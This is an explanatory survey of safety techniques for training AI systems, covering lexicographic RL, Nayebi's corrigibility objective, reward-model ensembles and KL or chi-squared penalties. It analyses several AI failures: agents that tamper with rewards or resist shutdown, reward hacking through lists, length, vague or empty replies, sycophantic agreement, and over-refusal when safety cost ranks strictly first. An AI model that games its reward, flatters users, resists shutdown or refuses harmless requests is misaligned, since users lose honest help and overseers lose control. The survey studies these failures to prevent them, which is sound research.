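*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two kinds of algorithm for finding policies that respect a strict order of goals. One kind estimates separately, for each goal, how well each action will turn out. If safety ranks first, the agent discards every action whose safety estimate is more than a tolerance τ below the highest, then uses the next goal to choose among the rest.

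| Action | Estimated safety | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.01 | 1 |
| Drive slowly | −0.03 | 6 |
| Overtake | −0.40 | 10 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, waiting is the only option left after the first step. With 0.05, driving slowly is left too, and the car chooses it because it has a higher reward than waiting. With 0.5, the car overtakes.

The algorithm needs some tolerance, τ, because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. To guarantee the correct order, τ must be smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions, which nobody can generally know beforehand. Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result for any tolerance, that in the long run the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on its top goal. With τ = 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is up to 5 points, or the equivalent of five more immediate collisions than the safest policy if each collision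 counts as −1.

The second kind of algorithm adjusts a policy directly. It improves safety first, then improves reward on condition that safety stays close to the level already reached. Skalse and colleagues show that both steps can run together as a single weighted sum. With two goals, the weight on safety relative to reward is

a₁/a₂ + λ,

where a₁ and a₂ are the learning rates for safety and reward and λ is a multiplier that enforces the condition. Their theory requires a₂ to shrink much faster than a₁, so the relative weight on safety grows without limit.

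They tested both kinds of algorithm in three simulated environments. In one, an agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step had a 10% chance of being pushed in a random direction. An agent of the first kind was the safest but earned no reward. Two agents of the second kind were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than any other method.

At a simulated road junction with heavy traffic, every method had about as many collisions as a driver choosing actions at random. The strict-priority agents still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent moves on to its second goal when it can't improve the first. On a real road, a car that can't learn to avoid collisions should not be driven. A limit on collisions would at least show clearly that the policy was unacceptable.

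*Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, presents an algorithm that changes the weights on rules during its search. For any two options, a large enough weight on the more important rule puts them in the right order. But when options vary continuously, another pair can differ so little on that rule that the same weight puts them in the wrong order, so no fixed finite weight works for every pair. The algorithm therefore starts with moderate weights and shrinks those on the less important rules as it searches.

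The speed of this change affects the result. In one test, the algorithm chose two numbers, x and y, each between −2 and 2. The first priority was to make y equal to 1 or −1, and the second was to get as close as possible to (1, 2). The table shows how often the algorithm found the best solution, (1, 1), from 10,000 random starting points.

| Weight on the second rule after k steps | Runs that reached the best solution |
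|---|---|
| 1/1.1^k | 2.5% |
| 1/(1 + 0.1k) | 73.5% |
| 1/(k + 1)^(1/4) | 100% |

In the first row, the second rule stopped affecting the search before the search reached the right place. Similarly, a developer who raises the weight on safety too quickly might end up with a safe but unhelpful model, even though a model that is both safe and helpful exists.

Penlington and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a simulated car with five ranked rules, from avoiding collisions down to staying in lane. They compared it with a method that optimises one rule at a time. In 15 versions of a scenario where another vehicle cuts in and brakes, their algorithm gave the better result in 13, usually by changing lane instead of waiting behind the traffic. They counted differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties.

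Across the 15 versions, the new algorithm did worse on average on the collision rule, which includes keeping enough clearance. Its mean violation was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the other method. A strict priority order applied to those averages would rank the other method first, regardless of how often it got stuck in traffic. Across 150 ordinary driving scenarios, however, the new algorithm had the lower mean violation on all five rules.

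### Nayebi's five ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for ranking an AI system's goals in this way. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. A 2015 definition requires it to shut down when asked, neither prevent nor seek its own shutdown, build only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its task.

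Nayebi first proves that a single reward of a certain kind cannot produce such an agent in every environment. Under this kind of reward, an agent earns nothing after shutdown, tampering replaces all future rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward because the measure is wrong. Suppose ordinary work earns one point a step and the discount factor is 0.9. Working for ever is then worth 10 points, shutting down is worth none, and tampering that fixes the reward at three points a step is worth about 27. An agent that maximises this reward will tamper if it can and otherwise resist shutdown.

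This proof depends heavily on its assumptions. A reward that penalised disobedience, tampering and catastrophes would not satisfy them. Nayebi's own solution is in effect such a reward, because it adds penalties for unsafe behaviour to the task reward. It has five goals, in descending order of importance.

1. Deference: the agent scores +1 for waiting for human approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
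2. Switch access: it loses points if its action changes the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it scores +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: it loses up to one point for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
5. Task: it scores between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

The agent maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. Although Nayebi calls this objective lexicographic, it is a weighted sum with gaps between the weights:

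α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) · α₅

The last condition compares the smallest possible loss from a harmful action with the largest possible gain. If |c_min| is the smallest impact that counts as a violation, the agent loses at least |c_min| · α₄ on caution. It can gain at most 2Bα₅ on the task, by moving from the worst score to the best. The exact penalty for the courier came from the same reasoning.

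With a smallest impact of 0.1, the fourth weight must be more than 20 times the fifth if B = 1, and more than 200 times the fifth if B = 10. The following whole-number weights satisfy every condition.

| Goal | Weight if B = 1 | Weight if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 34 | 313 |
| Switch access | 23 | 203 |
| Truthfulness | 22 | 202 |
| Caution | 21 | 201 |
| Task | 1 | 1 |

The large gap is between the safety weights and the task weight. The four safety weights can be close together, so their order is far from strict. In the first column, an action that changed switch access by 0.1 and improved caution by 0.2 would lose 2.3 points on the first and gain 4.2 on the second. An agent maximising the sum would make that trade, which strict priority would forbid. In Nayebi's game the conflict does not arise, because the best policy loses no points on either goal.

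For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible impact. The result doesn't depend on how rational the human overseer is.

The guarantee weakens once the agent has to learn the goals. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a multiple of the errors in learning and planning. If the estimate of caution can be wrong by 0.01 and the smallest impact is 0.1, the bound is above 4 × 0.01/0.1, or 40%. Larger weights can't bring it below 40%, because they also multiply the error. The actual failure rate could be much lower than the theorem guarantees.

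The multi-step theorem is more seriously limited because it requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total the agent could score in one step. The margin for caution is below |c_min| · α₄, and the weight conditions make the largest total more than 4.5α₄. If the smallest impact, |c_min|, is 0.1, the discount factor γ must therefore be below about 0.011, so a reward one step ahead counts for almost nothing. Even if the smallest impact is 1, the highest value allowed, γ must be below 0.1. A typical discount factor for a task with many steps is 0.99, so the theorem does not cover ordinary long-term planning. The bound on failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra step.

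One reply is that the four safety goals apply to each step separately, so an agent could use them as tests that every action must pass and plan ahead only for the task. This agent would follow a strict order of priority, and the discount factor would not weaken its safety goals. But this design would need a different proof, because Nayebi's multi-step theorem concerns an agent that maximises the discounted sum of all five goals.

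### When the second goal never counts

Critics of strict priority object that the second goal may never have any influence. An agent that is uncertain about the world will rarely find two actions with exactly the same probability of safety. The first goal then settles nearly every decision, and whether the agent is useful depends on luck. The grid agent that was very safe and earned nothing may be an example.

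The second goal matters only when options tie on the first, so the designer has to make ties common. One way is to use a tolerance, as in the algorithm for the three driving options. Another is to use a yes-or-no test, such as whether the agent has waited for approval. The agent can usually check this, and every action that passes gets the same score. Estimates of distant consequences are much less likely to tie.

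Ties also affect how often a language model refuses harmless requests. Suppose a cost model scores a refusal to discuss a medicine at −3.0 and a careful, accurate answer at −2.9, both of which count as safe. Under strict priority, the language model always refuses, however useful the answer is. A limit of zero on each response allows both, so the more helpful one is chosen. Strict priority over the rectified cost gives the same result, since both responses then have a cost of zero.

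A stricter rule can also make errors in the safety measure more harmful. Once a policy is comfortably within a limit, λ falls and training puts less pressure on measured cost. Strict priority keeps pushing measured cost to its minimum, so it optimises the proxy as hard as possible. The responses with the lowest measured cost may be refusals, evasions or texts that the cost model was never trained to score.

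When a constraint's weight, λ, changes during training, errors in the cost model can lower it. Suppose the cost model mistakenly scores one kind of harmful answer at −0.5. As training makes those answers more common, the average measured cost falls, and so does λ. The penalty then shrinks for the kinds of harm that the cost model scores correctly. Nayebi acknowledges a similar dependence on measurement, and says the remaining risk of reward hacking lies in how well people evaluate each goal.

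### Separating safety from the task

*FAITH* enforces safety with a separate filter instead of combining safety and reward in one training objective. A task policy proposes an action, and the filter changes it only as much as safety requires before the robot carries it out. The task policy trains with the filter in place but receives only the task reward. With a perfect filter, the best filtered policy would earn as much task reward as the best safe policy.

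In a simulated test, a humanoid robot with a safety filter walked while avoiding a protected area. It achieved a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another test, the robot had to avoid a person while being pushed. When the push was too strong for it to keep its balance safely, it fell away from the person. A filter that only rejected unsafe actions would have left the robot with no action to take if every available action were unsafe.

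The filter itself still learns from a weighted sum. Its training loss is the size of its change to the action plus λ times the predicted harm above the acceptable level, and λ increases during training. *FAITH* treats the result as a practical estimate rather than a formal guarantee. The task policy is trained to find high-reward actions that the filter allows, so it may also find actions that the filter wrongly allows.

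Some developers' written rules are absolute too, such as a ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon, while others let the model weigh benefits against harms. But a language model learns both kinds of rule from graded examples, and it gives almost every response some probability, however small. In the earlier example, a penalty reduced the probability of a harmful response to about six in 100 million. A billion responses to such prompts would still include about 60 violations.

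The absolute wording may still help during training. Graders don't have to judge whether an exception is justified, so no correctly graded example rewards one. If the model has to weigh a user's reasons, a good enough story can change the right answer, so a persistent user has a reason to keep inventing stories. Under an absolute rule, no story makes breaking the rule correct, though the model may still give in. But the rule also turns away the occasional vaccine researcher with a legitimate request.

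### Checking a modified agent

Whatever objective a developer uses, someone might later alter the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, we can define an agent that does something forbidden if that program finishes running and otherwise does nothing. A program that could check every agent could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible.

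This rules out any single method that works for all agents, but a developer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if its design is simple. It applies equally to agents trained with weighted sums, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

In practice, Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps at a time, which he proves can be done efficiently, and repeating the check regularly. He suggests checks about as long as current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens. An agent that behaves well for 1,000 steps and breaks a rule on the next would pass a 1,000-step check.

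## Reward-model ensembles

Penalties, limits and priority orders all depend on an accurate measure of harm. A reward-model ensemble is an attempt to improve that measure. Developers train several reward models, score each response with all of them and combine the scores, so that a response that one model mistakenly scores too high gains less from that error. They can do the same with models that score harm.

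Reward-model ensembles rely on their members making different mistakes, and to some extent they do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of the same size on human comparisons of summaries. On new pairs of the same kind, the largest models picked the preferred summary about 71% of the time, and their accuracies differed by less than a percentage point on average. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The comparisons didn't determine how to score unfamiliar text, so the scores depended on chance details of training. A policy optimised against one model will learn that model's quirks, which a second model may not share.

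### Three ways to combine the scores

Let R₁ to R_k be the scores that k reward models give to the same response. The usual combinations are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

R_mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

R_min = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

R_var = R_mean − λ · (1/k) · Σ(R_i − R_mean)²

Here λ sets the penalty for disagreement among the models, and is separate from the penalty weight on harm.

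Suppose a user insists that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and five reward models score three possible replies. The fifth model scores warm agreement too highly. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees warmly | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Corrects the mistake | 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
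| Avoids the question | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agreeing reply comes first under the mean, second under the minimum and last under the variance penalty.

If one model out of five overrates a reply by t points and the others agree with one another, the mean rises by t/5, so a large enough error will always rank that reply first. The variance is 0.16t², so with λ = 0.5 the third rule, the mean minus λ times the variance, changes the score by 0.2t − 0.08t². The reply gains at most an eighth of a point, at t = 1.25, and loses points once t exceeds 2.5. Under the minimum rule, the reply gains nothing unless the model that overrates it would otherwise have given the lowest score. However, a single model that underrates a good answer can lower its final score.

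Taking the minimum also requires the models to use the same scale. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, one model might score every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, and the minimum would then be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

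### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated OpenAI's gold-model experiment with ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members with the same pretraining, data and settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

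The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract says 70%). Using the ensemble's mean reward led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but using the minimum or penalising variance did not with either kind of label.

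With reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of the ensemble members' scores or penalising their variance reduced over-optimisation, but stopping it also required a weak KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and its policy ended up with a clearly lower gold score. Disagreement among the members helps explain why training on their mean score did worse. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean was apparently moving the policy towards responses that some members overrated.

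Adding a fourth reward model to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference. Larger reward models and more data brought further gains. However, the added label errors were random, and ensembles should cope better with random errors than with the systematic errors that people make.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare five-member ensembles that differed in pretraining with those that differed only in fine-tuning.

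In best-of-n selection of summaries, single reward models of the largest size achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%. Averaging five that differed in pretraining raised it to 90%, which removed about a third of the single models' losses. Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning was also most common with single models and rarest with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

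The choice of rule mattered much less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The results may differ because Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail only when they had corrupted a quarter of the labels.

These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same data, which could have shared the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. Ensembles still performed better in this evaluation, but it also showed more over-optimisation.

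Some exploits worked on every member:

- **Lists.** About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists. After training, about half of the answers were, both for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post. In the data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
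- **Missing detail.** When the reward measured whether a summary was consistent with its source, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The last case suggests a risk for safety terms. Summaries that make very few claims leave little room for error, and all the reward models scored them highly. Ensembles improved results only slightly on this task.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. The members may all extrapolate a slight preference for longer responses in the same way, so their scores agree even when all of them are wrong.

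### Cheaper ensembles and sturdier single models

Scoring every response with five models takes about five times the computation. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights (the numbers a network learns) of several reward models into a single model. The models must all start from the same pretrained network, because averaging networks trained separately from scratch doesn't work.

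Averaging weights also shrinks the effect of features that few of the models learned more than averaging scores does. Suppose a feature passes through two layers, so its effect on the score is the product of two weights. If all ten models learned the feature with both weights equal to 1, either kind of averaging leaves the effect at 1. If only one model learned it and the weights are zero in the rest, averaging the scores leaves a tenth of the effect, while averaging the weights leaves 0.1 × 0.1, or a hundredth. This should help with mislabelled examples, which different runs memorise in different ways. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging weights reduces such memorisation and that averaging scores does not.

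In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained on the merged model had a 79.4% win rate against one trained on a single reward model. Merging more models, up to ten, improved the policy and delayed its collapse but did not prevent it. The models being merged differed in data order, training settings and starting checkpoint for fine-tuning. They could not differ in pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the more useful kind of diversity.

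In other designs, the members share most of a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one 1.3-billion-parameter model three scoring heads and reports less over-optimisation than with an ordinary reward model. However, according to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small trainable additions throughout the network than when members differed only in the scoring head.

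Some researchers try to make a single reward model more robust instead. *HARVE* (2026) edits the vector in a reward model's scoring head. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) changes how the reward model is trained and penalises drift in the policy's whole distribution. According to *UMM-RM*, single models can still inherit systematic biases, and correcting one bias may shift the policy towards another.

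Developers can also train a reward model adversarially, by searching for responses that it overrates, asking people to label them and training the model again. Disagreement within an ensemble might guide this search, since at least one member must be wrong when two of them rank a pair of responses differently. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons this way worked no better than choosing at random. Searching by disagreement also can't find errors that all the members share, and it needs labellers who aren't fooled by the same responses.

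### How much correlated errors limit an ensemble

Suppose that each of k models has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't affect the first. The table shows how much of a single model's error variance is left.

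| Correlation ρ | Five models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Approaches 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | Above 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | Above 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | Above 90% |

When ρ = 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68% of a single model's error variance, and adding more models cannot bring it below 60%. Because the typical error is the square root of the variance, five models make the typical error only about 18% smaller.

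More optimisation can cancel this advantage. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overrates the response it selects by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any error that is the same for every response. An ensemble of five models whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.6 has the same bound at about 450 samples as a single model has at 64. If the errors were independent, the ensemble would reach that bound at about a billion samples. The value of an ensemble therefore depends mostly on how different its members' errors are.

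The correlation ρ between the errors of k models can be expressed as an effective number of models, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is how many independent models would give the same variance. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four evaluators, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. However, the true correlation may be lower, because they measured the errors against another learned model's scores, and they prove that noise in such reference scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators.

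*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families against labels from 100 people per item. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always.

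The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of these errors are debatable, because people themselves disagree on many of the items. But the effective number was also about 2.0 when the models chose the better of two responses, which is closer to a reward model's job.

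Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern in a small selection test. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five evaluators scored them. The answer with the highest average score was correct on 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Using all five evaluators beat using a single one by about three percentage points on average, and no other rule reliably beat the plain mean.

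The same weakness appears when an ensemble supplies the reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from different families, including the model itself. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate of convergence for averaged ensembles and uses it to explain why they reduce reward hacking. But an average can converge on true quality only if the members' errors cancel out, so averaging cannot remove a bias that has the same sign in every member.

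### Why an ensemble inherits the raters' preference for agreement

If raters favour replies that agree with the user, every reward model trained on their judgements will tend to give those replies extra reward. On a prompt where the user is wrong, we can write model i's extra reward for agreeing as b + e_i, where b comes from the raters and e_i from that model's own training. Averaging many models removes the e_i terms but leaves b.

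An ensemble may even make the reward favour agreement more consistently, because averaging removes noise and so represents the raters' judgements, including their bias, more faithfully. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply in 55% of mixed pairs, so b = 0.2, and that each model adds independent, normally distributed noise on each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single model then favours agreement on 66% of prompts, the mean of five models on 81%, and the mean of 25 on 98%.

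Agreement among the members is not evidence of accuracy in this case. If five models all give an agreeing reply 3 points and a correction 2, the agreeing reply may be better, or all five may overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these possibilities. The variance penalty doesn't help either. In their equal-variance model, the expected disagreement among the members and the variance of their average error add up to σ², so the more alike the errors are, the less the penalty detects.

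Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues measured sycophancy. The prediction that ensembles won't eliminate it is based on this arithmetic and on the similar failures with lists and length. Ensembles could still reduce the part of sycophancy that comes from one reward model's quirks, such as the fifth model's tendency to overrate warm agreement in the traffic-light example.

### Different raters, data and checks

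Using a wider range of raters would help if their biases differed. On the first dataset, Kohli calculates 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 for the language models, so people's mistakes seem to be more varied. But the calculation treats the majority's answer as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that most people share. For example, raters with opposing political views may all favour replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest using raters who did not write the prompts, but this is still untested.

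Another option is to hide the user's opinion from the raters, so they can't reward agreement with it. This is possible for a factual question with a hint attached, but not for a request for feedback on the user's own plan. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward inherits the blind spots of an AI judge, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't guarantee independence.

The evidence for different data is better, but it mostly concerns pretraining. Varying pretraining improved the selection of summaries, and it should help with errors that come from how a network represents unfamiliar text. It can't correct a preference that is present in every comparison, and neither can dividing the existing comparisons among the ensemble members. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

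Checks against facts are the most promising for sycophancy, because pleasing the user doesn't change a reference answer or a calculation. The effect of such a check depends on how developers combine it with the other scores, for example when they add a fact-checker's score to those of five reward models that share the raters' bias.

| Reply | Five reward models | Fact-checker | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
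|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 2 each | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Corrects | 1 each | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Agreement still scores higher under the mean, because the fact-check is a safety term with a weight of only one sixth and the other five scores outweigh it. The correction scores slightly higher under the variance penalty and clearly higher under the minimum. But under the minimum, a true statement will also lose if the fact-checker wrongly marks it as false.

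Optimisation can also exploit the check itself, as it did when the summaries became short and vague. Under the same pressure, a model might stop openly endorsing false beliefs and instead give replies too vague to be wrong. A user who is sure about the traffic lights could easily read such a reply as agreement.

Where there are no facts to check, developers have to rely on another learned judge, and it is hard to know whether to trust it. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges that they had kept out of their ensembles, each from a different model family. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank the same responses in opposite orders.

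## Weaker optimisation and measures kept out of training

An error that every judge shares does less harm if training optimises the score less strongly. Developers are also more likely to notice the error if they keep at least one measure out of training. Neither defence requires new weights or a better reward model.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to weaken optimisation is to end training before true quality starts to fall. A KL budget does this more formally by capping the policy's total KL divergence. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked.

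In the illustrative over-optimisation curves with α = 0.6, quality peaked at 55 nats when β was 0.20. Suppose a developer learns this from one reward model and stops at 55 nats with every later one. If the next reward model has a β of 0.15, the policy stops at a quality of 2.2, when further optimisation would have raised it to 3.0. If β is 0.30, quality peaks at 7 nats and falls back to zero by 55, so the policy is no better than the starting model.

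Developers can look for the peak by asking people to compare checkpoints, but telling a 60% win rate from a 58% one with reasonable confidence takes about 4,800 comparisons at each checkpoint. If the raters prefer flattery, they will put the peak in the wrong place.

Stopping early also gives up improvements. In the earlier example where responses that corrected the user earned one extra unit of reward, agreement with mistaken users fell from 20% to 8% at an optimisation pressure of 1, and to 1% at a pressure of 3. A developer who stopped at 1 would have left the rate at 8% instead of 1% for no benefit.

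### What a KL budget allows

A KL budget that seems tight can still allow a large change in behaviour. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can do something 76% of the time that the starting model does once in a million responses.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested KL budgets on an agent that played a teacher talking to a student. The open model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's starting model. The agent earned up to one point for each student reply, with more for replies that a small sentiment model scored as more positive.

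The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point, so when both stayed silent, the agent collected many half points before the conversation reached its length limit. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. These figures come from only six trained agents, because the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

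The agent used up much of its divergence budget in the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing to send them adds little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies was at least as high. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

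They trace the problem to the starting model, which only predicts what people would write. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out things that people would never do. Suppose people never do something but the model gives it a 1% chance. A policy that matches the model, and so does it 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

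A proof for an idealised predictor shows that a policy can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after any unprecedented event. How far the policy must diverge from the predictor to do this depends on how short a program could describe things like the event and the goal, and more human data barely reduces the danger. However, the predictor could not be run on a real computer. The experiment confirmed that training amplifies simple behaviours, but not the argument's other claim, that the most rewarding behaviours tend to be simple.

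One proposed remedy is a starting model that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the person being imitated. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the starting model asks for help with the remaining probability. Limiting a system's divergence from this starting model also limits its divergence from the person, but there is no known way to compute the starting model efficiently.

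### Capping the reward

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of a response by up to e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is a factor of 485 million. Halving the range reduces it to about 22,000.

A cap on the reward can also remove the advantage of a few extreme responses. In an earlier example, every correction earned 1 point, most agreeing responses earned 0, and a few charming ones earned 5. At an optimisation pressure of 3, the policy agrees with the user more than 99% of the time. Capping the reward at 1 means the charming responses score no higher than corrections, and agreement falls to about 1.5%.

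A smoother option is to pass the reward through a curve that flattens out. The function σ turns scores of 1 and 5 into 0.73 and 0.99, which shrinks the gap from 4 to 0.26. Both methods weaken the incentive for real improvements at the top of the scale. Neither helps on prompts where an ordinary agreeing response outscores an ordinary correction.

### A penalty that grows faster

Another option is to keep the reward and change the penalty. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the squared change in each response's probability ratio:

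D = ½ · E[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²],

where the average runs over the starting model's responses. With this penalty in place of KL divergence, the best policy has

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = 1 + (r(x, y) − ν)/β,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The constant ν makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, and it can never exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21.

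The table shows what happens to a behaviour that earns one point more than every alternative, with β = 0.05 for both penalties.

| Share at the start | After training with a KL penalty | After training with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| One in a million | 99.8% | 0.002% |

The χ² penalty therefore protects well against rare responses whose reward is badly wrong, but it doesn't protect against common sycophancy. A stronger KL penalty, with β = 0.33, would hold the one-in-a-million behaviour to the same 0.002%, but it would also limit useful changes. A good habit that starts at 20% and earns half a point more reward would reach only 53%, compared with 100% under the χ² penalty.

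Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this idea into DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio, log z, with z + log z, which combines the two penalties. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, a guarantee that ordinary DPO lacks.

In their main example, a decent response is common, while an excellent one and a worthless one are so rare that the data may contain neither. The fitted reward may rank the worthless response first by accident. If it does, DPO moves most of its probability to that response when the penalty is weak and hardly learns when it is strong. The new method mostly stays with the decent response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find the best penalty strength from the data, so a developer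 still has to guess how far to trust the reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested χ² penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was to reduce total commuting time. Higher speeds were associated with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but optimising speed alone made commutes longer than they had been before training.

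The penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. A small change in one action can lead to a very different situation, which a penalty on actions alone may miss. Including situations in the penalty improved true performance in every setting. χ² penalties were also less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties and often gave better results. The penalty strength the theory requires depends on how closely the proxy and true reward correlate before training. Developers can estimate this correlation if they have a trusted way to judge a sample.

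Developers may be slow to adopt such methods. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty appear in the literature and then disappear from the next generation of models.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a method with a more direct guarantee. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, it ranks ordinary actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. A language model could do this by drawing 1,000 responses, keeping the ten with the highest reward and choosing one of them at random.

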